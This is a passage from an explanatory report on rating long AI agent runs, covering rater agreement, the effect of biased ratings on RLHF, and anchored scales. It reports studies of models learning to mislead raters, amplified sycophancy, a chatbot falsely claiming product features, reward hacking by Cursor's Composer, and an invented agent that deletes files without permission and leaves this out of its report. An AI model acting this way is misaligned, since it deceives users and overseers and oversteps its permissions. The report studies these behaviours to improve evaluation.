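| Study | What raters judged | Raters | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Whether the run was safe | Two project members | 97% | Not reported |
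| *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* | Whether the agent completed the task | AI graduate students | 89–99% | 0.77–0.88 |
| Smith, Guo and colleagues | What the agent did | Crowd raters | 68% | 0.27 |
| Smith, Guo and colleagues | Whether the model's labels were correct | Crowd raters | 76% | 0.14 |

Length doesn't explain the low figures, since these conversations had at most twelve turns, while the runs in the other two studies could have dozens of steps. The raters weren't obviously in a hurry either. They spent 10 to 40 minutes on each conversation, and the project topped up their pay so that everyone earned at least £12.71 an hour.

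Expertise is one likely cause. The conversations dealt with privacy law, code reviews and research methods, and raters were told they didn't need to follow the technical details. The raters in the other two studies knew how agents work.

The questions also differed. In *LPS-BENCH*, every task has its own written criterion, so the raters look for something specific. In one task, a user asks an agent to book theatre seats for "the product leads" without naming them, and the agent has to notice this and other ambiguities before it tries to book. It is harder to say when an argument becomes persuasion, or when a reply counts as a refusal.

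Smith, Guo and colleagues read 48 cases in which raters had rejected the model's label. The model was clearly wrong in 12, and almost all of the other 36 came from ambiguity in the instructions. For example, the model counted any offer to change the proposal, while raters stopped counting once the other agent had rejected it, and both are reasonable readings of the question.

No study has given the same runs and questions to both crowd raters and experts, so nobody knows how much each cause contributes. But the question raters are asked clearly matters even when they come from the same pool. Kappa among the crowd raters was 0.39 for threats and 0.08 for refusals, although both figures are rough because they come from 53 conversations. Experts can also disagree badly, as did the students who looked for decisive errors in *LongRCA Bench*.

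A few of the crowd raters' results are much weaker after correcting for chance agreement. When they judged the model's findings about what the agents had admitted to, two raters agreed 81% of the time, but kappa was −0.04. Across all ratings, people accepted 89% of these findings. Two people who accepted 89% of them at random would agree 0.89² + 0.11² = 80% of the time, about as often as the raters did. This doesn't prove that the raters were careless, because if most of the model's findings were correct, even careful raters would have had few errors to catch.

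### Perfect agreement and missed failures

Kappa corrects for chance agreement between raters, but it doesn't measure whether they are right. Suppose 50 of 100 runs fail. Thirty fail visibly, with a crash or an unfinished task, and 20 fail quietly, like the misread request in the shop example. If two raters both flag only the 30 visible failures, they agree on every run and have a kappa of 1, but they miss 40% of the failures and report a failure rate of 30% instead of 50%.

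Now suppose that two raters who are more careful also find all 30 visible failures, and that each finds 10 of the 20 quiet ones. If they find the quiet ones independently, the expected overlap is 5. Each would also find 5 that the other missed, so they would disagree on 10 runs.

| Raters | Agreement | Kappa | Failures that each finds | Failures that at least one finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both find only visible failures | 100% | 1.00 | 30 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
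| Each also finds half the quiet ones | 90% | 0.79 | 40 of 50 | 45 of 50 |

The second pair is better in every way that matters to the developer, yet has the lower kappa. Improving just one of the first two raters would also lower kappa, from 1 to 0.78. A project that drops the raters who disagree most with the others could therefore lose those who find quiet mistakes.

Raters are most likely to agree and still miss an error when something misleads them all in the same way, such as a confident closing summary or an incomplete list of criteria. If the criterion for the shop run mentioned only customers' consent, two careful raters could agree that the agent failed and never record the deleted folder.

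In Zhang and Esposito's study, a checklist missed a problem with a test version of the interviewing agent. The average overall impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10 within a few weeks, while the checklist index hardly moved. One reviewer did almost all of this scoring, so the scores aren't evidence about agreement. But if the company had relied on the checklist alone, a second reviewer who agreed on every item would only have made the company more confident that nothing was wrong.

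Low agreement can be misleading too. If one rater always scores exactly one point lower than another, they never give the same score and kappa is zero or below, even though they rank the runs in the same order. Weighted versions of kappa reduce this problem by treating a one-point difference as less serious than a four-point difference. Projects that use numerical scales should also report the average difference between raters, because it shows whether they disagree about the runs or only about the scale.

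### Reliability in 55 published papers

Many published evaluations don't give readers enough information to judge their ratings. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, examined 55 papers on agent evaluation and related methods published from 2022 to 2026. Of these, 26 reported no measure of agreement that corrects for chance, and another five gave only the raw percentage. Eleven used a measure that didn't suit their design, such as an unweighted kappa on a five-point scale.

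These counts don't show how common such problems are in the field, because Caban chose the papers to cover different kinds of failure. Five of the papers did no rating of their own. Without them, the share of papers with no chance-corrected measure would be between 42% and 52%, depending on how many of the five were among the 26.

A missing kappa isn't always a fault, either. Several of the 26 papers describe benchmarks that score agents with fixed rules, which give the same answer every time. That answer can still be wrong, as with the overly literal rules that *AgentRewardBench* tested.

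In Caban's own coding, agreement again depended heavily on the question. Caban and three language models independently coded all 55 papers. Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle more than two raters and missing ratings, was 0.83 for which measure a paper had reported, but only 0.54 for whether that measure suited the paper's design. The four coders' figures for the share of papers with unsuitable, incomplete or missing measures ranged from 61% to 84%, so Caban's figure of 80% is much less certain than the count of 26.

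Raters can also show high agreement on a different question from the one a reader cares about. *WebArena Verified*, a revised set of tasks for web agents, reports a kappa of 0.83. Caban counts this as good practice but points out that the raters were judging whether the tasks were well specified, not whether agents had completed them.

Caban proposes that alpha should be at least 0.70 for ratings of safety and 0.80 for ratings that decide whether a system is released. Ratings like those of the crowd workers would fall far below these thresholds. But in the example of 100 runs, the two raters who missed every quiet failure would pass the stricter threshold with a perfect score, while the more careful pair, with an alpha of 0.79, would narrowly fail it.

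## What training does with biased ratings

When developers train an agent on human ratings, errors in the ratings can change how the agent behaves. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses a reward model fitted to raters' comparisons. The model gives each output a number called its reward. Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

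- P(A beats B) is the probability that a rater prefers output A to output B.
- r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two outputs.

When a reward model gives two outputs equal rewards, it predicts that raters will split evenly between them. If the rewards differ by 1, it predicts that 73% of raters will choose the output with the higher reward. Developers adjust the model until its predictions fit the raters' choices as well as possible.

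The agent then attempts many tasks, the reward model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty keeps the agent from moving too far from where it started. As Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain, an agent that trained perfectly under this penalty would produce each attempt with a probability proportional to

p(A) × e^(β r(A))

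- p(A) is the probability of the attempt before training.
- β is how hard training pushes towards higher rewards.

Suppose 20% of an agent's attempts end with an overconfident summary, and these get 1 point more reward than the others. Training would raise their share to 40% if β is 1, and to 83% if β is 3. A modest preference among raters can therefore lead the agent to end most of its attempts with an overconfident summary.

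Shapira and colleagues tested this kind of amplification on sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's mistake. For each question containing a mistake, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, then scored the answers with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. When the researchers sampled several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, larger samples led to more agreement on those questions and less on the others.

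Raters may not be responsible for all of the bias in trained models. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models can rely on surface features more than human judges do.

### Errors that cancel and errors that stay

A simple model of a rater's score for run A combines the errors from the previous sections:

score(A) = Σ wₜaₜ + G(A) − c + noise

- aₜ is the quality of step t, and wₜ is the weight that the rater gives it.
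- G(A) is the effect of the rater's general impression, or halo.
- c is the rater's severity.

If the same rater also scores run B, the difference between the scores is

Σ wₜ(aₜ − bₜ) + G(A) − G(B) + noise

Comparing two runs cancels out a rater's severity only if the same person judges both. If a project turns a 4 from one rater and a 3 from another into a preference, that preference may reflect only a difference in strictness. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) points out that comparisons also reduce the effect of a rater's standards drifting over time, because the rater doesn't have to keep an absolute scale in mind. But the interview reviewer who was especially strict about pauses would still favour a faster agent in a direct comparison.

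Independent noise does little harm when there are enough ratings. Suppose 62% of fair raters would choose a careful run over a careless one with a confident summary. If a quarter of the raters flipped a coin instead, the share would fall to 59%, which still favours the careful run. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested reward models trained on graded ratings and found that a systematic shift in the ratings hardly affected the models. Random labels did more damage, but accuracy on a benchmark fell gradually. It was 80% with 25% random labels and 72% with 75% random labels, and it fell to about chance only when every label was random.

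By contrast, collecting more comparisons does not correct a halo effect that all raters share. If the confident summary adds 1 point to every rater's score for the careless run, only 38% of raters choose the careful run. A hundred comparisons would be enough to estimate that share to within about 10 percentage points, and ten thousand to within about 1, but the more precise estimate would still favor the careless run.

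*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stressful working conditions could shift many raters' preferences in the same direction, even if they work independently, and that averaging their ratings would not remove the shift. The paper offers this as a hypothesis and has no data showing that it happens. Fatigue could have a similar effect on raters of long runs if it makes most of them rely on first impressions.

 

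In training, the competing attempts come from a single agent. Some will sound more confident than others, and if confidence sways most raters, training will favour the attempts that sound more confident.

Recency bias also remains, because the weights wₜ are still in the difference. Standard methods of learning rewards from whole runs assume that raters judge each step separately and add up the results with equal weights. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) questions that assumption, citing the peak-end rule. In robotics, *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) tries to build the rule into the method by assuming that a robot's behaviour seems best at some point before a person steps in to correct it. Developers of other agents can't easily copy this, since nobody has measured how raters weight the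 steps of a long run.

Mistakes that raters overlook don't affect the comparisons. Training on overall ratings makes all the steps of a highly rated run more likely, including any bad ones. Over many runs, training removes a bad habit only if the runs that contain it get lower ratings on average. If raters of the invented shop run never notice deleted folders, training on their ratings won't teach the agent to stop deleting them.

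### Where the effort goes

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates what recency could do to an agent. Suppose that a run has four phases of equal true worth, such as reading the request, exploring the files, building the export and checking it. Quality in each phase is the square root of the effort spent on it, and total effort is 1. All raters weight the phases 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so

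rating = 0.1√e₁ + 0.2√e₂ + 0.3√e₃ + 0.4√e₄

where e₁ to e₄ are the efforts. True quality is the plain average of the four square roots.

A little extra effort in phase t raises the rating by wₜ / (2√eₜ) per unit. At the highest possible rating, this gain is the same in every phase, since otherwise the agent could raise its rating by moving effort between phases. The effort in each phase is therefore proportional to its squared weight. The squared weights are 0.01, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.16, which sum to 0.30, so the first phase gets 0.01 / 0.30, or about 3%, of the effort.

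| What drives the agent | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Phase 4 | Rating | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True worth | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Half true worth, half ratings | 12% | 19% | 29% | 40% | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Ratings | 3% | 13% | 30% | 53% | 0.55 | 0.46 |

The middle row is based on an idea from *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026), in which an agent can respond partly to the evaluator's weights and partly to the true ones. In that row, the agent gets most of the increase in rating with about a quarter of the loss in quality.

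The result depends on several assumptions:

- The raters share the same bias. If half of them had the opposite weights, the average weights would be equal and the distortion would disappear.
- Total effort is fixed. If training also made the agent 20% more productive, true quality would return to 0.50.
- Each extra unit of effort in a phase adds less than the one before. If quality were simply equal to effort, the agent would put everything into the last phase, but average true quality would stay the same.
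- The phases contribute separately. If a run is only as good as its weakest phase, as when a misread request ruins everything built on it, true quality falls from 0.50 to 0.18.

Wang and Huang prove a more general result, based on work by the economists Holmström and Milgrom on employees with several tasks. Under their assumptions, an agent always puts too little effort into qualities that the evaluation doesn't cover. They also argue that the problem gets worse as agents get more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If every pair matters, 10 tools create at least 55 things to check and 20 tools create at least 210, so if the evaluation only doubles in size when the number of tools doubles, the share it covers falls by about half. This argument probably overstates the difficulty, since one check of the final state can cover many interactions.

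### Approval and correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training raises human approval more than correctness. They trained small models on two tasks, answering questions about long stories and writing short programs. People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. The judges had 3 minutes for each story question and 10 for each program. Approval rose on both tasks, but correctness hardly improved.

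| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Only the story tasks used reward models trained on human judgments. For the programming tasks, the reward was for passing the two simplest tests. This simulated checking by people, who typically wrote two or three simple tests.

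The story results have a serious problem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models never received the stories. When they supplied the full text for the general reward model, and also switched to a newer model that reasoned before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the stories cut again, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They didn't repeat the human ratings or retrain the models in the other two settings.

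People approved more wrong answers from the trained models. But a model that can't find the right answer, and isn't rewarded for finding it, can raise its reward only by sounding more convincing. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary training. It is more relevant to projects where raters see only an agent's plan or final summary, since those raters can't check the work either.

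In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in short shopping conversations. They trained one version of a chatbot on ratings given right after the conversation and another on ratings given once the buyer had learned whether the product met their needs. A separate language model played the raters during training. As training on immediate ratings went on, simulated satisfaction rose while the real benefit to the customer fell.

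Two hundred people then tried the chatbots. Immediately afterwards, they rated the two versions almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. After they learned how their purchases had turned out, their average rating of the version trained on immediate ratings fell to 2.65, while the other's stayed about the same, at 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% for the version trained on immediate ratings and 23% for the other.

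In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how often a chatbot said that a product had a feature the customer wanted, before and after the first kind of training. When the chatbot had no information about the feature, it made this claim in 20.9% of cases before training and 84.5% afterwards. When its information showed that the feature was missing, the rate rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

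These customers couldn't see the product details, so even a perfectly careful rater would have been misled. The studies are evidence about missing information more than about halo or recency. They also show that knowing the outcome can help raters who can't otherwise check what they were told.

The best-known case with real users is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became noticeably more sycophantic, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after release. Users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version, while some expert testers had felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI believes the new reward weakened the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy, but several other changes in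 the update may have contributed.

### Long runs and checkable results

None of this evidence comes from long agent runs. A developer could collect some by having people rate runs from before and after training, on tasks where a hidden check of the final state shows whether the agent succeeded. If approval rose much more than the success rate, the agent would have learned to please raters without doing better work.

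The closest case comes from Cursor, a company that trains its coding agent, Composer, partly on real sessions with users. Part of the reward depended on the agent's edits to the code, and Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. It also learned to make invalid tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because the company discarded examples with invalid calls instead of penalising them. Composer exploited the design of the reward both times, so neither habit shows that raters made mistakes.

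Much agent training uses results that a computer can check instead of human ratings. Pulse 2.0's *Cursor*, a news report on Composer 2.5, describes tasks in which the agent must rebuild a deleted feature and tests determine its reward. A confident summary doesn't affect test results, but tests can miss damage they don't check for, such as the shop's deleted invoice templates.

A check of the final result also reveals little about individual steps. Cursor notes that one failed tool call among hundreds barely changes the final reward, so it adds written hints at the faulty step during training. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) instead uses the user's next message, because a correction or rejection can show where a run went wrong. This method helps only when users' reactions contain that information.

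Training still relies on human judgment where no automated check covers what people want. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues that automated checks can't capture the variety of real requests to coding agents, and instead infers users' verdicts from what they write and do. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) trains on sessions that ended in a purchase and calls purchases reliable evidence that the agent met the user's needs. That seems too optimistic, given how many buyers in Liang and colleagues' experiment regretted their choice.

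Users' reactions could contain more rater error than paid ratings, because most users have no reason to read the whole run. If a shop owner reads only the summary at step 60 and replies with thanks, that reply is in effect a good rating for the run. A system that learns from such replies would reward the misreading and the deletion along with the repair.

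## Behavioural anchors and checklists

A behavioural anchor defines a point on a scale by describing observable behaviour. For example, an anchor for a 2 on care describes what an agent at that level does, so that raters do not each decide for themselves what a 2 means. A checklist splits the judgment into small items that the rater marks as met or not met. Both mainly address scoring, the last of the four stages of a rating.

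### How Smith and Kendall built their scales

The psychologists Patricia Smith and Lorne Kendall introduced anchored scales in 1963. Their procedure has five steps:

1. People who know the work describe critical incidents, which are concrete examples of good or bad behaviour.
2. The developers sort the incidents into dimensions, such as dealing with customers or planning.
3. A second group, who haven't seen the sorting, gets the incidents in mixed order and sorts them again. The developers drop any incident that the second group doesn't reliably put back in its original dimension.
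4. Judges rate how good or bad each remaining incident is.
5. The developers keep the incidents on which the judges agree, and place each one on the scale at its average rating.

Suppose ten reviewers apply steps 3 to 5 to three incidents from coding agents, using a dimension called "acts within its permissions".

| Incident | Reviewers who choose this dimension | Ratings from 1 to 5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
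| Deletes the only copy of a folder nobody mentioned | 10 of 10 | Nine 1s, one 2 | Kept, at 1.1 |
| Rewrites a working function to make it faster | 5 of 10 | Not needed | Dropped |
| Sends a test email to a real customer | 9 of 10 | Five 1s, five 4s | Dropped |

The reviewers' average score for the test email is 2.5, which none of them chose. Dropping the email as an anchor keeps the scale clear, but agents will still send such emails, and raters will have no anchor for them. A project should therefore keep a list of disputed incidents and decide how to score each one. *Integrating behavioral assessment in instructional design for competency-based medical education*, a guide for medical teachers, similarly recommends planning in advance how to rate unclear behaviour.

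All this takes time and money. To reduce the cost, Kell, Martin-Raugh and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Methods for Developing Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scales*, collected incidents online from 68 people for 12 job-interview questions, and found the incidents good enough to build scales from. Agent developers can get incidents more easily from their old transcripts, which are full of them.

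Reusing someone else's scale is riskier. *A View of What Can Happen When Behavioral Expectation Scales are Developed in One Setting and Used in Another* compared a transplanted anchored scale with a simple numerical one. Raters agreed slightly more on the anchored scale, but with the simple scale they were less lenient and better at telling people apart. The paper attributes the simple scale's advantages to raters having had no part in developing the anchors, or to some anchors not suiting the new setting. Anchors written for a coding agent could likewise be a poor fit for a shopping agent.

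### Counting behaviour instead of judging it

A behavioural observation scale lists specific behaviours, and the rater marks how often each one occurred. Gary Latham and Kenneth Wexley, who developed the format, argued that it simplifies the rater's task, because the rater only has to observe and record.

Murphy, Martin and Garcia challenged this in *Do behavioral observation scales measure observation?* (1982), which reports two experiments in which 91 undergraduates rated videotaped lectures. They found that raters' recall of behaviour followed their judgments of the lecturer's traits. A rater may remember that a lecturer was clear and infer that the lecturer must have given plenty of examples. If so, the answers look like counts but reflect the rater's general impression, as any other rating would.

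This objection is weaker for transcripts, because a rater can go back and count, and a program can count some things exactly. Counts work well for faults that matter because they are repeated, such as an agent running the same failed search eight times. They are a poor measure of rare, serious acts. In the invented run for the online shop, the agent deletes a folder without permission in one of its sixty steps. On a scale of how often it does this, from "almost never" to "almost always", the correct answer is "almost never", which normally earns a good score.

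### Small differences and a disputed criterion

Early comparisons of scale formats were disappointing. Borman and Dunnette (1975), in *Behavior-Based Versus Trait-Oriented Performance Ratings*, had 23 US Navy officers rate their subordinates on anchored scales, on the same scales without the anchors, and on scales for personality traits. The anchored version did somewhat better on three of four measures, which concerned leniency, halo, agreement and how well the ratings separated people. But format never explained more than 5% of the variance. (That is small but not negligible. In a comparison of two equal groups, it would correspond to a gap of nearly half a standard deviation.)

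Some of the benefit of anchored scales may come from choosing the dimensions carefully rather than from the anchors. In *An empirical comparison of the relative effects of rater response biases*, 30 graduate students rated three of their professors. Leniency and one form of halo appeared with every format. Some evidence suggested that carefully derived dimensions reduced leniency, and the versions with and without anchors both used these dimensions.

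In 1980, Frank Landy and James Farr reviewed the field. Landy later recalled that they had considered hundreds of articles from the previous 30 years. They found no clear evidence for any one format. *When Rating Format Induces Different Rating* recounts that they called for a moratorium on research into formats.

Later critics argued that the studies had used the wrong criterion, because most had judged formats by indices of leniency and halo, which barely correlate with accuracy. Hoffman, Gorman and colleagues (2012), in *Evidence for the Effectiveness of an Alternative Multisource Performance Rating Methodology*, therefore doubt the negative verdict on scale design. The same objection applies to studies that favoured anchored scales because they reduced halo or leniency, so the question remains open.

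Hoffman and colleagues then tested accuracy directly. They had 151 undergraduates watch videotapes of two managers, each meeting a member of staff, and rate the managers on five qualities. Three trained assessors had agreed on reference scores. One group used a scale with definitions and a checklist for each quality, and another used a scale that also gave examples of effective and ineffective behaviour. Unlike Smith and Kendall's anchors, the examples weren't tied to particular points on the scale.

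Each gain below is the difference between the two groups' averages, in standard deviations, calculated from the published figures. The first four rows are Cronbach's components of accuracy, measured as errors, so lower is better, while higher is better in the last row.

| Measure | Without examples | With examples | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevation | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| Differential elevation | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
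| Stereotype accuracy | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Differential accuracy | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Correlation with reference scores (transformed) | 0.62 | 1.03 | 0.83 |

The second and third gains were not statistically significant. For all five measures together, Hoffman and colleagues report an effect size (partial eta squared) of 0.18, close to the 0.19 for a group that instead practised with scored examples. The 0.18 isn't comparable to Borman and Dunnette's 5%, because its calculation combines the five measures in whatever way best separates the groups. With groups of about 50, chance alone would produce a value of about 0.05 on average.

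The same paper includes a field study of managers on an executive business course. Their supervisors and staff rated 131 of them on an ordinary form and 190 on a form that added definitions and examples. The average correlation between ratings of different qualities was 0.58 with the first form and 0.40 with the second. The lower correlation could mean less halo, but the critics had rejected this kind of evidence, and nobody had reference scores for these managers. The two groups also came from different years, and the redesign changed other parts of the form.

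Pulakos (1984), in *The Interactive Effects of Format and Training on Performance Appraisal Accuracy*, found that no rating format was the most accurate for every quality. In the experiment, 144 undergraduates rated videotaped managers talking with a difficult subordinate. Averaged over five qualities, untrained students' ratings correlated with reference scores at about .74 on anchored scales and .76 on observation scales. For resolving conflict, the correlations were .46 on anchored scales and .81 on observation scales, but for motivating the subordinate, they were .81 and .69. Pulakos warns that the formats can be compared only approximately, since anchored scales measure the quality of behaviour and observation scales measure its frequency. Even so, a project that rates agents should probably test a format on each quality separately.

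### A scale for "acts within its permissions"

The following anchors for agents are invented. A real project would test them on runs and have the people who own the affected systems check the order of the levels.

| Level | What the agent does | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Accesses and changes only what the request covers or requires, and asks if the limits are unclear | Asks the owner before removing old files |
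| 4 | Reads private material that it doesn't need, but neither shares it nor makes unauthorised changes | Opens staff pay records while looking for the customer table |
| 3 | Makes an unauthorised change that the owner can undo, and reports it | Renames a folder and mentions this in the summary |
| 2 | Makes an unauthorised change that the owner can undo, and doesn't report it | Renames a folder and leaves this out of the summary |
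| 1 | Does unauthorised harm that nobody can undo, or deliberately gets round an access restriction | Deletes the only copy of a folder |

The scale also needs a rule for combining steps, because different anchors can fit different parts of the same run. Here, **the run gets the level of its worst action, however many sound steps it also contains**. Reporting a change can raise that action from level 2 to level 3, but an irreversible loss stays at level 1 even if the agent reports it. If the rater can't tell whether an action was authorised or whether a backup exists, they write "cannot tell" and someone checks.

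In the sixty-step run, the deletion at step 21 is at level 1, so the run gets a 1. If there had been a backup, the deletion would be at level 2, because the closing summary doesn't mention it. If there had been a backup and the summary had mentioned the deletion, it would be at level 3.

The repair around step 40, which changed how the shop stores dates, is harder to place. If the export needed correct dates, the repair was within the request. If not, it was an unauthorised change, even though it improved the shop's software. The misreading at step 8 doesn't belong on this scale, because the agent was trying to do what the owner had asked. The rater should mark it down on the scale for following instructions. Taking points off for it under permissions too would have the same effect as halo.

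A rule based on the worst action gives the same score to an agent that loses one folder and an agent that loses ten, so the project should also record the number of breaches. The rule also produces more low scores on long runs. If every step has a 0.5% chance of a level 1 breach, 5% of ten-step runs get a 1, compared with 26% of sixty-step runs and 53% of 150-step runs. Those scores correctly describe the harm in each run, but a project that compares two agents should give them the same tasks and also report breaches per step.

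### Single criteria and whole tasks

Checklists are now common in agent benchmarks. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a simulated iPhone with 26 apps and a fictional owner. Each of its 133 tasks has between 4 and 13 criteria, and a run can last up to 50 steps.

Four people graded 128 runs by Claude Opus 4.6, marking each criterion as pass or fail and then judging whether the whole task succeeded. Jang and colleagues compared each person's answers with those of a model judge.

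| Annotator | Runs | Kappa, whole tasks | Kappa, single criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 47 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| B | 28 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| C | 27 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| D | 26 | 0.77 | 0.69 |

Jang and colleagues suggest that people judge single criteria more consistently than whole tasks, but their figures support this only weakly. Going by the percentages of agreement, the four annotators disagreed with the judge on only 8, 2, 1 and 3 whole tasks, and differences that small could easily be due to chance. Each annotator also graded between 217 and 397 criteria, and kappa varies less when it is calculated from more judgments.

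The figures don't measure agreement between people either, because each annotator graded a separate set of runs. Across all 128 runs, the annotators and the judge agreed on 86% of criteria. If two people graded the same runs and each agreed with the judge on 86% of criteria, they could agree with each other on anywhere from 72% to 100%, depending on how often they disagreed with the judge on the same criteria.

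Annotator A agreed with the judge most about single criteria and least about whole tasks. Jang and colleagues attribute this to borderline runs, in which the agent met most of the criteria but not all. Raters who agree on every criterion can still disagree about whether such a run succeeded overall.

Averaging checklist items can give a high score to a run that failed its task. In one run, an agent correctly reported the fare and arrival time for a ride but stopped before pressing the button to request it. The run still scored 0.80 on the checklist. Opus 4.6 met 81% of the criteria on average in its better setting, but completed only 52% of the tasks.

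Checklist results also depend on how a project combines evidence from different steps. Jang and colleagues tried a second judge that looked at each screenshot separately and counted a criterion as met if any step seemed to meet it. This judge wrongly accepted 188 criteria, while the judge that saw the whole run wrongly accepted 79. An agent can set an alarm correctly and later change it by mistake, so the right time on one screenshot doesn't prove success. However, a single step is enough to establish that an agent breached its permissions.

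The wording of criteria probably affects agreement too. The main judge and the annotators agreed on all 27 criteria about tapping or selecting something, but disagreed on about 15% of the criteria about whether the agent had reported or answered correctly. A criterion such as "names the correct restaurant" should be easier to apply than "gives a good summary".

*LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026) uses anchored scales from 1 to 5 to score long runs in which agents turn designs into working web pages. Experienced engineers wrote the scales so that a judge can tell the levels apart by checking the transcript, for instance to see whether the agent created a file of shared colours and styles before building components. On the same 92 runs, average agreement between model judges was higher with the engineers' scales (kappa 0.60) than with scales written by a model (kappa 0.46). This suggests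 that expert knowledge improves a scale, but it doesn't show how much the anchors contribute or whether human raters would benefit equally.

### People and a model on the same anchors

*A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (Kocielnik, Knudsen and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement between human raters on anchored scales. The study examined what experienced surgeons say to trainees during operations. GPT-4o proposed six qualities of good feedback, each with a five-point anchored scale. Two people who knew the field practised on 30 remarks and then rated 30 others, which GPT-4o also rated.

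The figures are kappas weighted by the size of each disagreement.

| Quality | Between the two people | Between the model and the people's average |
|---|---|---|
| Encouragement | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Actionability | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Urgency | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Reflection | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Clarity | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Timeliness | 0.44 | 0.54 |

The two people agreed well on most qualities but much less on timeliness, possibly because they could tell how encouraging a remark was from its words, but had to know what was happening in the operation to judge whether it came at the right moment. Anchors for agents could have the same weakness. For example, "Asks before a risky action" is hard to apply if the transcript doesn't show what the user had already allowed.

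Kocielnik and colleagues compared the model with the average of two people, which contains less individual noise than one person's ratings, so the model's higher figure for timeliness doesn't mean that it was more accurate than a person. All the figures are also imprecise because there were only 30 remarks. For example, the 95% interval for agreement between people on encouragement runs from 0.46 to 0.91.

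GPT-4o's two sets of ratings of the remarks agreed almost perfectly, with kappas from 0.92 to 1.00. The researchers had chosen settings that minimise random variation, so this agreement shows that the ratings were repeatable but doesn't show whether they were correct.

No group in the study rated the remarks without anchors, so the anchors' contribution is unknown. The remarks were also short enough for a rater to keep a whole one in mind while choosing a level, which is impossible with a run of sixty steps.

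### Where anchors help, and where they don't

Anchors are most likely to help at the scoring stage. The interviewing agent's reviewers differed on how long a pause is too long, and an anchor could define the limit in seconds. Both reviewers would then use the same limit, though this would not settle whether two seconds or four is right for candidates.

When raters combine their judgements of a run into one score, their agreement depends mostly on the written rule. Without it, one rater might give the shop run a 1 for the deletion, while another gives it a 4 because the other 59 steps were sound, and both could cite an anchor. Anchors may also reduce halo by giving the rater something specific to look for under each quality. Hoffman and colleagues' results suggest this, but written instructions alone didn't prevent halo among the crowdworkers who checked short AI answers. A project could test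 this by having the same runs rated on two forms, one with anchors and one without, and using reference scores to check whether any reduction in halo came with more accurate ratings.

Anchors also don't make raters remember what they read. A form can help by requiring raters to cite a step number as evidence for every score, though the form then becomes a partial record of the run as well as a scale.

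A clear description of level 1 also does not make a rater notice the deletion at step 21. Suppose that 60% of raters notice it and that all raters apply the anchors perfectly. Those who notice it give the run a 1. If the others see no other breach, they give it a 5, and the average is 2.6. Two raters chosen at random then agree only 52% of the time. More detailed anchors would not change the average or the agreement rate, because every rater already applies the scale correctly.

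Reading the anchors before the run may help raters notice the faults the anchors describe. Pulakos cites experiments by the psychologist Anne Treisman and colleagues in which people heard a different list of digits in each ear and had to tap whenever they heard a letter. They caught about 80% of the letters in the ear they were attending to and 23% in the other. Reading a transcript is a very different task, but fixed lists may carry a similar risk, since raters who search for deleted files may become less likely to notice something else.

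Suppose a later agent, while building the same export page, signs the shop up for a paid online service that starts charging after a month. A checklist about files and customer data would have no item for this. The permissions scale covers it in principle, but its examples might lead raters to think only of files.

An open question at the end of the form can ask what else the agent did that the owner wouldn't have wanted. The project can then add the reported events to its collection of incidents and repeat the sorting and scaling. Raters may find more breaches with the new list than with the old one, so they should re-rate some old runs with it before anyone concludes that agents have become less careful.

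## Diaries and step-by-step records

An appraisal diary is a log of a person's actions that a rater writes soon after observing them and rereads before giving a rating. A manager might note in March that an employee calmed an angry customer, then reread the note for the annual review in December.

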